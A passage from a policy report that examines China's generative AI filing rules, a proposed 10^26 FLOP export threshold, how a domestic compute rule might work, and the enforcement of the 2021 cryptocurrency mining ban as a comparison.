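| Opens a chatbot or programming interface to the Chinese public | Yes, if the service has public opinion attributes or mobilisation capabilities |
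| Runs a public chatbot on weights that another developer published | Yes, on the same condition; the duty falls on whoever runs the chatbot |

#### Training

One provision of the measures, Article 7, applies to training. It requires providers to use lawful data and lawful base models, respect intellectual property and improve the quality of their training data. A separate national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, sets security requirements for collecting, preparing and using that data. But a developer becomes a provider only by offering a service, so a company that never launches its model has no duties under Article 7, although general laws on data and privacy still apply.

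#### In-house use

The exemption for in-house use has no size limit. A company could run thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write its software or do its AI research and still fall outside the measures. Some risks that worry safety researchers arise at this stage. Developers could lose control of a model, or a thief could copy its weights, before its public release.

#### Published weights

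The filing duty is less clear for developers that publish weights. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide services, including through programming interfaces. A developer that uploads weights isn't generating content for anyone, so the natural reading is that it does not have to file. CAC could argue that the developer supplies technology to other people's services and therefore falls under the deep synthesis rules, but those rules would require only an algorithm filing.

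This gap matters more in China than in most countries. Jernite and colleagues counted 15 Chinese organisations and four American ones that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters (weights) on the Hugging Face platform since the start of 2025. A Chinese developer that also runs a chatbot has to file for the chatbot, but people can download the weights whatever happens to that filing.

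#### Models on phones and laptops

Providers must file even if the model runs on the user's own device. The filings of September and October 2026 included three services that run on phones. In November, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to a report that Apple's AI service had completed filing for tablets and laptops, so CAC applies the filing requirement to foreign companies too.

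### What officials learn about training

Neither the measures nor the filing standard requires a company to report its training compute, the chips it used or the data centre where training took place. CAC does not appear to have published its application form, which may require more information than the rules do. Even if it does, officials would receive that information only after training, when the company was preparing to launch.

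Peking University's registration form, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), shows that an institution can easily ask about models earlier, since it covers projects still in development or testing. Staff have to say whether they are pre-training a model or adapting an existing one, whether the base model is Chinese or foreign, and whether it has a filing number. They also describe the model's architecture. But the university doesn't ask about compute or chips, and it asks for a server location only when a service is already running.

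CAC and other agencies can learn more by inspecting a provider. Under Article 19, providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. (AGORA's translation has "models" where the Chinese has "scale".) The scale of the data is useful because officials can estimate training compute from it if they also know the size of the model:

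training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, only the active weights count. A model with 100 billion active weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Inspectors could therefore apply a rough compute threshold to services already on the market without seeing data centre records, though there is no sign that they do.

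### Enforcement by CAC

In June 2025, CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and AI agents. The campaign's targets included poor management of training data and services that had skipped filing or registration, but not training compute.

Regulators have also prioritized labelling. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and in February 2026 CAC cracked down on unlabelled AI-generated false information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The market regulator, a separate agency, published five cases of unfair competition involving AI that same month.

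The measures have limited penalties of their own. Article 21 refers first to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which carry fines. Where those laws are silent, officials can warn the company, publicly criticise it or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Suspension is a severe punishment for a chatbot company, but it doesn't affect a developer whose model isn't available to the public.

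Local officials may also hesitate to be strict. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that local governments steer AI companies with financial incentives and selective oversight rather than rigid enforcement. Provincial offices review each filing first, and most provinces want successful AI companies.

### Does China already have a release gate?

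In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. According to the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), China will soon face the same decision about a model of its own and already has a process for making it.

There is a good case for this view. Companies are used to testing their models and submitting the results before launch. Provincial and national offices have handled more than a thousand filings, and the display rule makes unfiled services easier to spot. The system also covers the services that most people in China use. The country had more than 700 million generative AI users by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Few other governments have as much experience checking models before public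 release.

The requirement to file before launch rests more on practice than on the text of the measures. The final version dropped the draft's explicit requirement to apply before launch, and it refers providers to the filing procedure in the algorithm rules, which set a deadline after launch. Guangzhou's guide nevertheless calls the procedure a filing for "going online". CAC can probably keep requiring companies to file before launch, since few Chinese companies would challenge the regulator over the wording.

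CAC's filing review mostly checks content. The 31 risks include promoting terrorism, endangering national security and endangering somebody's health, so a question about making a weapon could appear in the tests. But the standard has no separate test of whether a model can evade human control, break into computer networks or help somebody build a biological weapon. A model that has these abilities but refuses to use them would pass. If its developer published the weights, other people could retrain it to stop refusing.

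The 90% pass rate is also a poor fit for severe risks. A model can pass even if 200 answers in a sample of 2,000 contain a listed risk. If it gave useful instructions for a biological weapon in 20 of the 2,000, it would still score 99%. A pass rate makes sense for offensive or inaccurate answers, where each failure does limited harm, but one correct answer about a weapon could cause a disaster.

The filing system is also weak at tracking updates. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their in-house assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026, CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on its list and developers were replacing their models frequently. Some companies may file a new version as a new service, but many updates still seem to go unreported to the regulator.

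Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax are also among the organisations that drafted the standard. One named drafter, Shen Juncheng, is presumably the MiniMax employee of the same name whom China Daily quoted in September 2026 praising China's AI rules. Industry involvement is normal in technical standards and brings in expertise that officials lack, but it also makes the standard less likely to include a test that leading Chinese models would fail.

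On balance, China has a working system for screening public chatbots, but it would stop a dangerous model only if the danger showed up as forbidden content. The system's main value for safety is that it would give officials procedures to build on.

### What would have to change

CAC could require public services to be tested for dangerous capabilities without a new law. Article 17 requires assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which the government can revise, and the filing standard has already changed since its first draft. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that CAC had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats as risks.

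A useful test would measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and the result would depend on the model's worst answers rather than its average ones. CAC would need specialists in biology and computer security, or outside laboratories it trusted, because companies have an interest in finding their own models safe. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever a company replaced the model behind a filed service.

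Published weights and in-house use would be harder to cover because Article 2 exempts work that does not reach the public. The government would have to amend the measures or write a separate rule. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 gives it some political support for doing so. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that a new article in the law commits the state to better monitoring and evaluation of AI risks and stronger safety oversight. But that article describes what the government will do and does not require developers to report anything.

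To cover training runs in progress, the filing rules would need a different trigger. Developers would have to report any plan to use more than a certain amount of compute, before they knew what the model could do or whether they would release it. CAC would also need information from data centres to catch developers that failed to report, but MIIT runs the compute register. The two agencies could start by comparing company registration numbers. A company that had rented thousands of chips for months and had never filed a model would be worth inspecting, though this check would miss developers that train on their own chips.

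Officials would also need the power to pause the training run. The strongest measure in Article 21 is suspending a service, and a model still in training does not yet provide one.

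## Could China run a compute threshold at home?

In October 2026 Chinese officials proposed a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would apply to exporting models, not training them. A domestic version could use the same number and several existing registers and inspection powers. But it would also need advance notice of training runs and the power to stop them, which the filing rules don't provide.

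### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. AI accounts for 23 of the 40, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. MOFCOM's spokesperson said 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence.

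The technical criteria are in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that goes through the annex item by item, reports three tests for large models. So does Rong (荣 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews. A developer would need a licence if its model met any one of them:

- training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
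- the model ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Other criteria do not depend on size. The draft bans the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as a service, and restricts those trained on the less sensitive "important data". It also restricts advanced AI agents and chip designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below.

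The clauses on computing clusters apply to those with more than 10,000 accelerator cards. They cover fast links between chips, software that keeps a training run going when chips fail, and methods for combining different kinds of chip. In Rong's reading, a company would need a licence to sell a complete design for such a cluster to a customer in the Middle East, or to hand over the source code of its management software. The controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies, so Huawei could still sell finished chips abroad.

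The draft does not restrict most of the AI business. Foreigners can keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

The controls exclude technology that is already public, including released open-source models. Future open-source releases qualify for automatic licences, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) also reports. Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is not because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the ranking test. Its published version is also exempt because its weights are already public.

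The ministries do not appear to have published a final list since comments closed on 15 November, so the three tests are still proposals.

### The part already in force

From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on MOFCOM's website before it exports any technology on the draft list. This applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add further cases. The requirement also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

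DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that both had then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax made a similar statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October, according to Token Runner.

The announcement requires companies to register but not to wait for permission, so *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, goes too far in calling this an "approval". The quick turnaround also makes it unlikely that anyone in government tested the models first.

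Still, MOFCOM may learn through the registrations about some open releases that CAC does not know about. CAC's filing system for AI services probably does not cover a developer that only publishes weights, but DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently treated publication as an export that they had to register. However, the registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

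### Why this is not a threshold on training

The ministries based the proposal on China's foreign trade law, and the spokesperson gave the deciding question as whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A developer could use 10^27 FLOP to train a model in Guizhou, run it inside the company, sell access to it worldwide through a programming interface and never need a licence. It could also train a model entirely in Malaysia, in which case the weights might never leave China because they were never there. (The developer might still have exported restricted technology if it sent its training software abroad.)

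The proposal partly grew out of fears of losing technology. Rong traces it to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The NDRC blocked the sale in April 2026. MOFCOM also mentions safety, including the need to keep AI under human control, but the large-model tests would do little to improve safety inside China.

Even so, Chinese officials have picked a number for the draft, as they would have to for a domestic rule. They did so after closed-door talks that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Yuyuan Tantian says clear numbers spare companies from guessing what regulators want and let the government concentrate its limited staff on real risks. The same reasons would apply to a rule on training.

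Companies also have to decide for themselves whether the draft covers their technology. If a model meets neither of the other two tests, its developer has to know the training compute to decide, and has to be able to defend the figure if MOFCOM asks. The developer may not have to report the figure. The published summary of the registration form does not mention training compute, though the full form may require more information.

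Counting the operations is hard because a developer has to decide whether to include abandoned runs, later rounds of training, and the compute another model used to generate the training data. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now wanted clearer operating guidance.

The 10^26 test may also decide very few cases. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which it uses 50 billion at a time, on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. The model would need a licence because of its parameter count, not its compute. With the same data, it would have to use more than 550 billion parameters at a time to reach 10^26. Later rounds of training would add to the total, but they would need about ten times as much compute as the first to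 reach the threshold.

### Three thresholds compared

The European Union and California impose duties on the developer of a large model, whether or not the model crosses a border. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
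| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report before release; report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework |
| China's draft export list | At least 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Get a licence before exporting the model |

The EU's rule comes closest to requiring developers to report before training. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it usually knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP well before it does. California's law applies once a developer has started training a model above its threshold, but most of its duties concern publication, release and incidents.

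If China applied the number in its export rules at home, its domestic threshold would be ten times the EU's. Few Chinese developers would be affected at first, which would make the threshold easier to adopt. But it would also exclude most of the country's leading models if they resemble the example above.

### What Chinese scholars have proposed

Chinese legal scholars suggested compute as a criterion for domestic law well before the export draft. In March 2024, a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a scholars' draft of an AI law. It proposed stricter supervision of "critical AI", including foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or use, which regulators would set.

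Their draft would regulate large models inside China, which the export list does not do. But the draft sets no numerical threshold, so no developer could tell whether it was covered. A domestic rule could combine the draft's duties with a precise threshold like the one in the export list.

A roundtable of legal scholars also made an unofficial proposal in 2026, when officials were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models. According to Gradient Flow, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. These options again concerned who could use a model rather than how developers trained it. Neither proposal has legal force, though China's planned legislation on data, compute and algorithms could adopt parts of them.

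### What a run of 10^26 FLOP requires

A threshold is only enforceable if the activity above it is large enough to find. The number of chips needed for a training run is:

chips = training compute ÷ (speed per chip × share of speed used × seconds)

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), assuming that each chip is rated at 10^15 operations per second, about as fast as an H100, and achieves 40% of that speed: 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 40 megawatts before cooling, roughly 160 times the minimum for MIIT's compute register.

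The 40% is realistic. Li (李 2026), in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地*, gives 35–40% for top laboratories training trillion-parameter models and 38–43% for data centres more generally. The article promotes a Sugon networking product that is supposed to raise these figures, so Li has a reason to present them as low. But the number of chips needed is not very sensitive to them. The developer would need 33,000 chips at 35% and 27,000 at 43%.

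Precision makes a bigger difference. A developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic would need only about half as many chips for the same number of operations.

A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, or slower chips in larger numbers.

| Cluster | Speed per chip (operations per second) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10^15 | 290 days |
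| 20,000 H100s | 10^15 | 145 days |
| 29,000 H100s | 10^15 | 100 days |
| 10,000 Huawei cards of the type in Xiamen's manual | 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.8 years |
| 100,000 of the same Huawei cards | 2.8 × 10^14 | 103 days |

The Economic Information Daily reported in October 2026 that China Mobile's computing centre in Hohhot has about 20,000 AI cards. It did not name the cards, but if they were as fast as H100s, the centre could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. With the slower Huawei cards, the run would take nearly a year and a half. China Mobile's longest uninterrupted training run there lasted 22 days, so a developer would have to restart from saved copies of the model several times.

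If that 22-day run used all 20,000 cards at 40% of an H100's speed, it came to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the lower European threshold. With the Huawei cards, it would come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. Officials who knew only how many cards ran and for how many days could not tell whether the model was above the threshold. They would also need card types and usage readings like those that Xiamen asks for.

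### A domestic rule, piece by piece

The existing pieces belong to different agencies. MOFCOM has the number, MIIT has the data on machines, and CAC reviews models before public launch.

| Piece | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP in the draft export list | Any effect on domestic training |
| Notice before training | No national duty found | A duty on the developer |
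| Cluster registration | MIIT's register of sites; chip counts from the 2025 census | A trigger based on the speed of connected chips |
| Customer checks | Customer identities and declared uses, at least in Xiamen's manual | A duty on cloud firms to flag large training jobs |
| Audit | CAC inspections of public services; energy inspections | Access to training logs and unreleased models |
| Penalties | CAC can suspend a public service | A power to pause a training run |

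The most important missing requirement is notice before training. A developer planning the 29,000-chip run could submit a short form a month before it starts, listing the expected training compute, the site, the dates and the planned safety tests. It would already have worked out most of this to reserve the chips. The threshold would have to apply to the total compute used across every stage of a model's training, or a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP into two halves and report neither.

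Developers could fairly object that the form would reveal when a company expected to finish its next model, since some of its competitors are state-owned. The government could limit who sees the forms, as Shanghai did with its census data.

With cluster registration, officials would know where to look for unreported runs. A sensible trigger would be a cluster fast enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% use. That is about 8 EFLOPS, equal to 8,000 H100s or 28,000 of the Huawei cards. The trigger has to use speed instead of the export draft's measure of "10,000 cards", because 10,000 H100s would need ten months to complete such a run and 10,000 of the Huawei cards would need nearly three years.

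If all of China's 2,592 EFLOPS of AI compute in September 2026 had been in clusters of exactly that size, there would have been only about 330 of them. The real number must be lower because much of the capacity is in smaller sites and some is in much larger ones. MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, which would raise the maximum to about 1,200. A modest team could keep track of that many sites. The plan also calls for more automated monitoring of compute, so MIIT wouldn't need to build a new system to add a question about how many chips share a fast network.

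Customer checks would cover developers that rent chips. A cloud firm would confirm the real customer behind each large contract and alert the regulator when the rented chips could reach, say, a tenth of the threshold. 10,000 H100s at 40% use would reach that level in 29 days. The regulator would also need to know which customers had the same owner, to catch a developer that spread its work across several providers.

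The state telecom carriers would be the easiest place to start. At its Hohhot centre, China Mobile monitors hardware and software along the whole chain and manages different brands of chip through one AI platform. The Economic Information Daily has listed projects there, including models for oil wells and for grading forage grass, so the operator knows roughly what at least some of its tenants are training. But no outside provider can check what Alibaba and Tencent train on their own clusters.

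An auditor would compare the developer's notice with other records, such as electricity bills. The 29,000 chips would use about 97 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, again before cooling. If a developer declared a run of 10^25 FLOP on the same kind of chip, it should have used closer to 10 gigawatt-hours. Much higher use would justify asking for the training logs, though it would not prove that the developer had lied, because the developer might also have used the chips to answer customers' questions.

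Auditors would also want to test the finished model. Yuyuan Tantian argues that many research institutes and government departments could do this, because testing a leading model takes far less compute than training one. It is right about the compute, but auditors would still need specialists to run the tests and, for unreleased models, the developer's cooperation.

Penalties would have to be large enough to deter developers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 29,000-chip run would cost about $140 million in compute. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add less than 1% to that. Developers would worry more about a regulator with the power to pause the run, because during a pause they would be paying for idle chips while their competitors continued.

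Developers could still avoid most of these checks by training on chips rented abroad.

### Would the number go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. Developers could then build an equally dangerous model below the threshold without having to report it.

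Supporters of thresholds can reply that training compute is meant to pick out models for closer study, not to measure how dangerous they are. Developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. Regulators can also change the threshold. If they wanted to keep watching only the most advanced models, they would raise it as training runs grew. But a threshold meant to catch a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would have to fall as models needed less compute to pose that danger.

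MOFCOM has promised to update its catalogue, and its spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies that were no longer advanced. That makes sense for exports, because there is little point in guarding something everyone has. It would work poorly for a safety rule, because a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after it stops being advanced.

The draft's ranking test avoids some of this problem because the top ten changes with the field, so the test needs no revision. But a model can't be ranked until it exists, so the test cannot trigger a notice before training. It would also exclude the eleventh-best model, however capable that model was. A domestic rule would work better if compute triggered the early notice and a test of dangerous abilities triggered any stricter duties.

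The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Developers increasingly improve results by spending compute after the initial training. Some of this is further training, which a rule can add to the total. But they also let a finished model reason for longer or run thousands of copies at once, which uses no training compute. In this way, a company could get much more out of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without reaching the threshold.

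Cluster registration would partly cover this, because running thousands of copies of a model takes a lot of chips, whatever the copies are doing. Officials could ask the owners of the largest clusters what they run, as well as what they train. But neither the threshold nor the cluster register would reveal somebody running a few copies of a published model on rented chips.

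## Can the state enforce its rules on computing?

Beijing has tried once to eliminate a whole kind of computing, when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The ban shut down much of the industry within weeks, but China still had about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2026. The state's routine inspections of data centres concern energy, though officials learn more about AI from them than that purpose suggests. The ban and the inspections both depend on local governments, which often profit from the computing they are supposed to police.

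### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing, and the winner of each round receives new coins. The competitors, called miners, use machines that can do nothing else. They measure speed in EH/s, a unit equal to 10^18 guesses per second that does not convert into EFLOPS.

In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining. Some local governments had attracted miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity. Some miners disguised their mines as cloud computing or data centres to avoid regulators, according to *密织防范网络，淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, an article on the news site Huanqiu.

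A State Council committee called for a crackdown on virtual currency mining in May 2021. In June, Sichuan, whose hydropower had made it a mining centre, announced that it had identified 26 suspected projects and would close any it confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan had already acted against mining.

The main national order came in September, when the NDRC and ten other central bodies banned new cryptocurrency mines and told existing ones to wind down. Provinces were responsible for enforcement in their territory, and cities and counties carried it out. The order also changed local officials' incentives, because the central government would count the blocking of new mines when it assessed how well local governments saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*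 (2021). Courts helped by refusing to uphold mining contracts, which made it riskier to invest in a mine.

The NDRC asked local officials to investigate abnormal electricity use, call in loans and end tax breaks. Investigators could also trace miners through their internet traffic, because most miners' machines have to keep contacting a pool, a service that combines many people's computing power and shares the rewards. According to Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021), this traffic reveals a machine's location, which leads investigators to an electricity account.

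Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal cryptocurrency mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. The miners used some 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 11 megawatts on average. If that figure covers all the addresses, each drew an average of about 2.4 kilowatts, roughly the capacity of one standard rack. The 29,000-chip cluster needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would draw nearly four times as much power as these miners combined.

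In November 2021 the NDRC announced that it would concentrate on industrial-scale cryptocurrency mines and state-owned organisations (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). In 2022 Shanghai's economic commission told data centre operators to check their own sites and their customers for mining, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

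Officials who protected miners also risked punishment. In 2023 a court jailed Xiao Yi, a former city party chief in Jiangxi province, for life, as Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reported. Xiao had taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, so his sentence is weak evidence of how severely officials are usually punished for tolerating a mine. But the court did treat his illegal help for miners as part of his wrongdoing.

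### How much mining stopped?

The best-known figures, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), put China's share of global mining at zero in July and August 2021 and at 22% in September. The centre's location data end in January 2022. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, publishes estimates for later years.

| Period | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
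|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, its researchers estimate where mining takes place from internet addresses rather than by counting machines. A few mining pools tell them where their users' addresses appear to be, and the researchers assume that all other miners are distributed in the same way. These pools cover only 32–38% of the world's mining, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China.

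Miners can also disguise their location by sending traffic through a server elsewhere. Cambridge's map shows 3% of the world's mining in Germany, where the researchers know of no significant mines. The researchers also doubt that Chinese miners could have found or built enough hidden sites to go from nothing to 30 EH/s in a month. Many probably never stopped mining, but hid behind foreign servers during the crackdown and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. Miners usually avoid distant servers because the delay can cost them rewards, so the data should be more reliable in calmer periods.

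Better evidence that the ban worked comes from the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, which researchers can estimate without locating anyone. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and did not return to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, until late December. Figures for a single day are noisy, but a drop of well over half means that many machines shut down. Many then restarted abroad. American capacity rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022.

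The ban did not cause the whole decline. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share was already falling sharply before June.

The fall in China's share of Bitcoin mining from 21% in 2022 to 12% in 2026 isn't a clean trend either, because the two estimates use different methods. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* describes a method that combines data from pools with machine sales and the use of particular mining software. The world's mining capacity also grew so much that China's capacity nearly tripled even as its share fell, from about 40 EH/s in January 2022 to 115 EH/s in 2026.

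Newer mining machines need less electricity per guess, so power use will have grown more slowly than the number of guesses. Assuming the machines now in China use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, they draw between 2.3 and 3.5 gigawatts. That would supply around 60 to 85 of the 29,000-chip AI clusters. Illegal mining in China therefore probably still uses as much electricity as a large AI industry, five years after the ban.

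LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a repost of a Reuters story, attributes the comeback of Bitcoin mining in China to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) says most people in the industry accept that mining never entirely left the country.

Officials are still trying to enforce the rules, and Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, credits enforcement in Xinjiang with reducing underground Bitcoin mining. China's mining capacity fell by 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But Bitcoin had also lost about half its value since October 2025, which made older machines unprofitable everywhere. In the latest quarter, China's capacity fell by 4% and the world's by 6%, so the price drop may explain as much of China's decline as enforcement does.

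### Are AI clusters easier to police?

A frontier training cluster would be much harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine. Researchers at Cambridge think covert miners kept operating by using electricity from outside the public grid and spreading out over many small sites. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can put ten in a warehouse and ten more in another province. The chips in a training cluster have to exchange data constantly over fast links, and a 40-megawatt cluster needs a substation. However, spreading training over several sites weakens any rule based on the size of a single site.

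Miners can also power down instantly when electricity is short, which the AI capacity replacing them cannot yet do, Luxor's chief operating officer, Ethan Vera, told Philpot. He meant this as a benefit to the grid, but it would also help a miner who heard that inspectors were coming.

Once inspectors are inside the building, though, a mine is easier to police than an AI data centre. A mining machine has only one use, so finding it proves the offence. A hall of Ascend chips is legal, and the same chips may be training a model one week and serving customers the next. Jiangsu's method of tracing addresses wouldn't help much, because a training run can continue for months without any outside communication. Small-scale use of a published model on rented chips is more like covert mining than frontier training is, because it needs few machines and they can be almost anywhere.

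The mining ban was also politically easier than an AI safety rule would be, because the NDRC regarded mining as a waste of electricity that contributed little to the economy and wanted to eliminate it. AI is a national priority, so a safety rule would have to restrict certain training runs while officials encouraged the rest. The ban shows that Beijing can make local governments turn against an industry they had courted, but not that it can make them police an industry strictly while they continue to court it.

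### How an energy inspection works

Energy inspections are the closest thing China has to a regular physical check on data centres. MIIT set out the procedure in its February 2024 manual, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*. The inspections cover large data centres, defined in Chinese planning rules as those with at least 3,000 standard racks, and smaller ones that the authorities manage as major energy users. For the smaller ones, MIIT suggests a minimum of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to an average load of only 1.1 megawatts.

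The company first checks itself, filling in forms on its buildings, equipment, meters and electricity use. It also lists any problems, with a timetable for fixing them and the person responsible. The local industry department then hires an inspection agency to review the report. If the figures are incomplete or inconsistent, the company must correct them and resubmit the report.

Inspectors then visit the site. They mostly check the company's own measurements and do not install their own meters. They check whether the company's meters are accurate, correctly placed and recently tested, and compare its figures with monthly records and bills. They recalculate the site's energy efficiency ratio from a full year's readings. They copy or photograph important records and may question staff, and both sides sign the findings.

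If an inspected site is using energy unreasonably, the authorities send the company a letter that describes the problems and recommends improvements. The manual sets no fines of its own and leaves punishment to other laws. The province then sends MIIT a summary of all its inspections.

#### What the forms reveal about AI

The inspection forms cover much more than energy. A company has to report whether it uses the data centre itself, rents out racks or sells computing services. It also has to report what share of its servers use GPUs and what kind of work they do, such as AI training or inference, which are among MIIT's examples. The topics Shanghai listed for the 2025 census did not cover this, so the inspections may be the better source on which big sites train models.

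Companies also report their computing equipment's monthly electricity use, and they must supply a floor plan and name the substations that feed the site. A 29,000-chip training run would add about 29 gigawatt-hours a month for a little over three months, which an attentive inspector would almost certainly notice.

But companies choose the "AI training" label themselves and can choose "mixed" instead. The forms have no field for a model's name, its training compute or the customer training it. The information also arrives late. In Shanghai's 2026 round, sites covered by energy limits had until 11 September to report on 2025, so officials might not read about a run that began in January 2025 until some 20 months later. By then, its developer could have released the model and trained its successor.

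#### Shanghai's inspections

Shanghai's list includes smaller facilities than MIIT's category of large data centres. It covers computing facilities above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts of equipment, enough for about 1,400 H100s. For 2026, 上海市经济和信息化委员会, the city's economic commission, picked 17 facilities for a detailed energy inspection and listed another 94 that had to report on whether they met their energy limits. The previous year's notice, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), listed 10 for inspection and 77 for reporting. Part of the increase comes from giving separate entries to buildings that previously shared one.

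The list includes private companies as well as the state carriers. Tencent's AI computing centre and an Alibaba cloud site were both among the 17, and two buildings of the AI company SenseTime were among the 94. This matters because the national computing network and the identifier codes largely miss the clusters that such companies keep for their own use, while energy inspectors have a routine reason to enter them.

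However, inspectors may never visit many of the 111 facilities. The commission decides which sites to visit after reading the self-assessments. Both of its notices also cite a State Council instruction to strictly control inspections of businesses. The commission promises to deal with violations according to the law, but the notices do not report how many sites failed in earlier rounds or what happened to them.

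### Why local officials may not look closely

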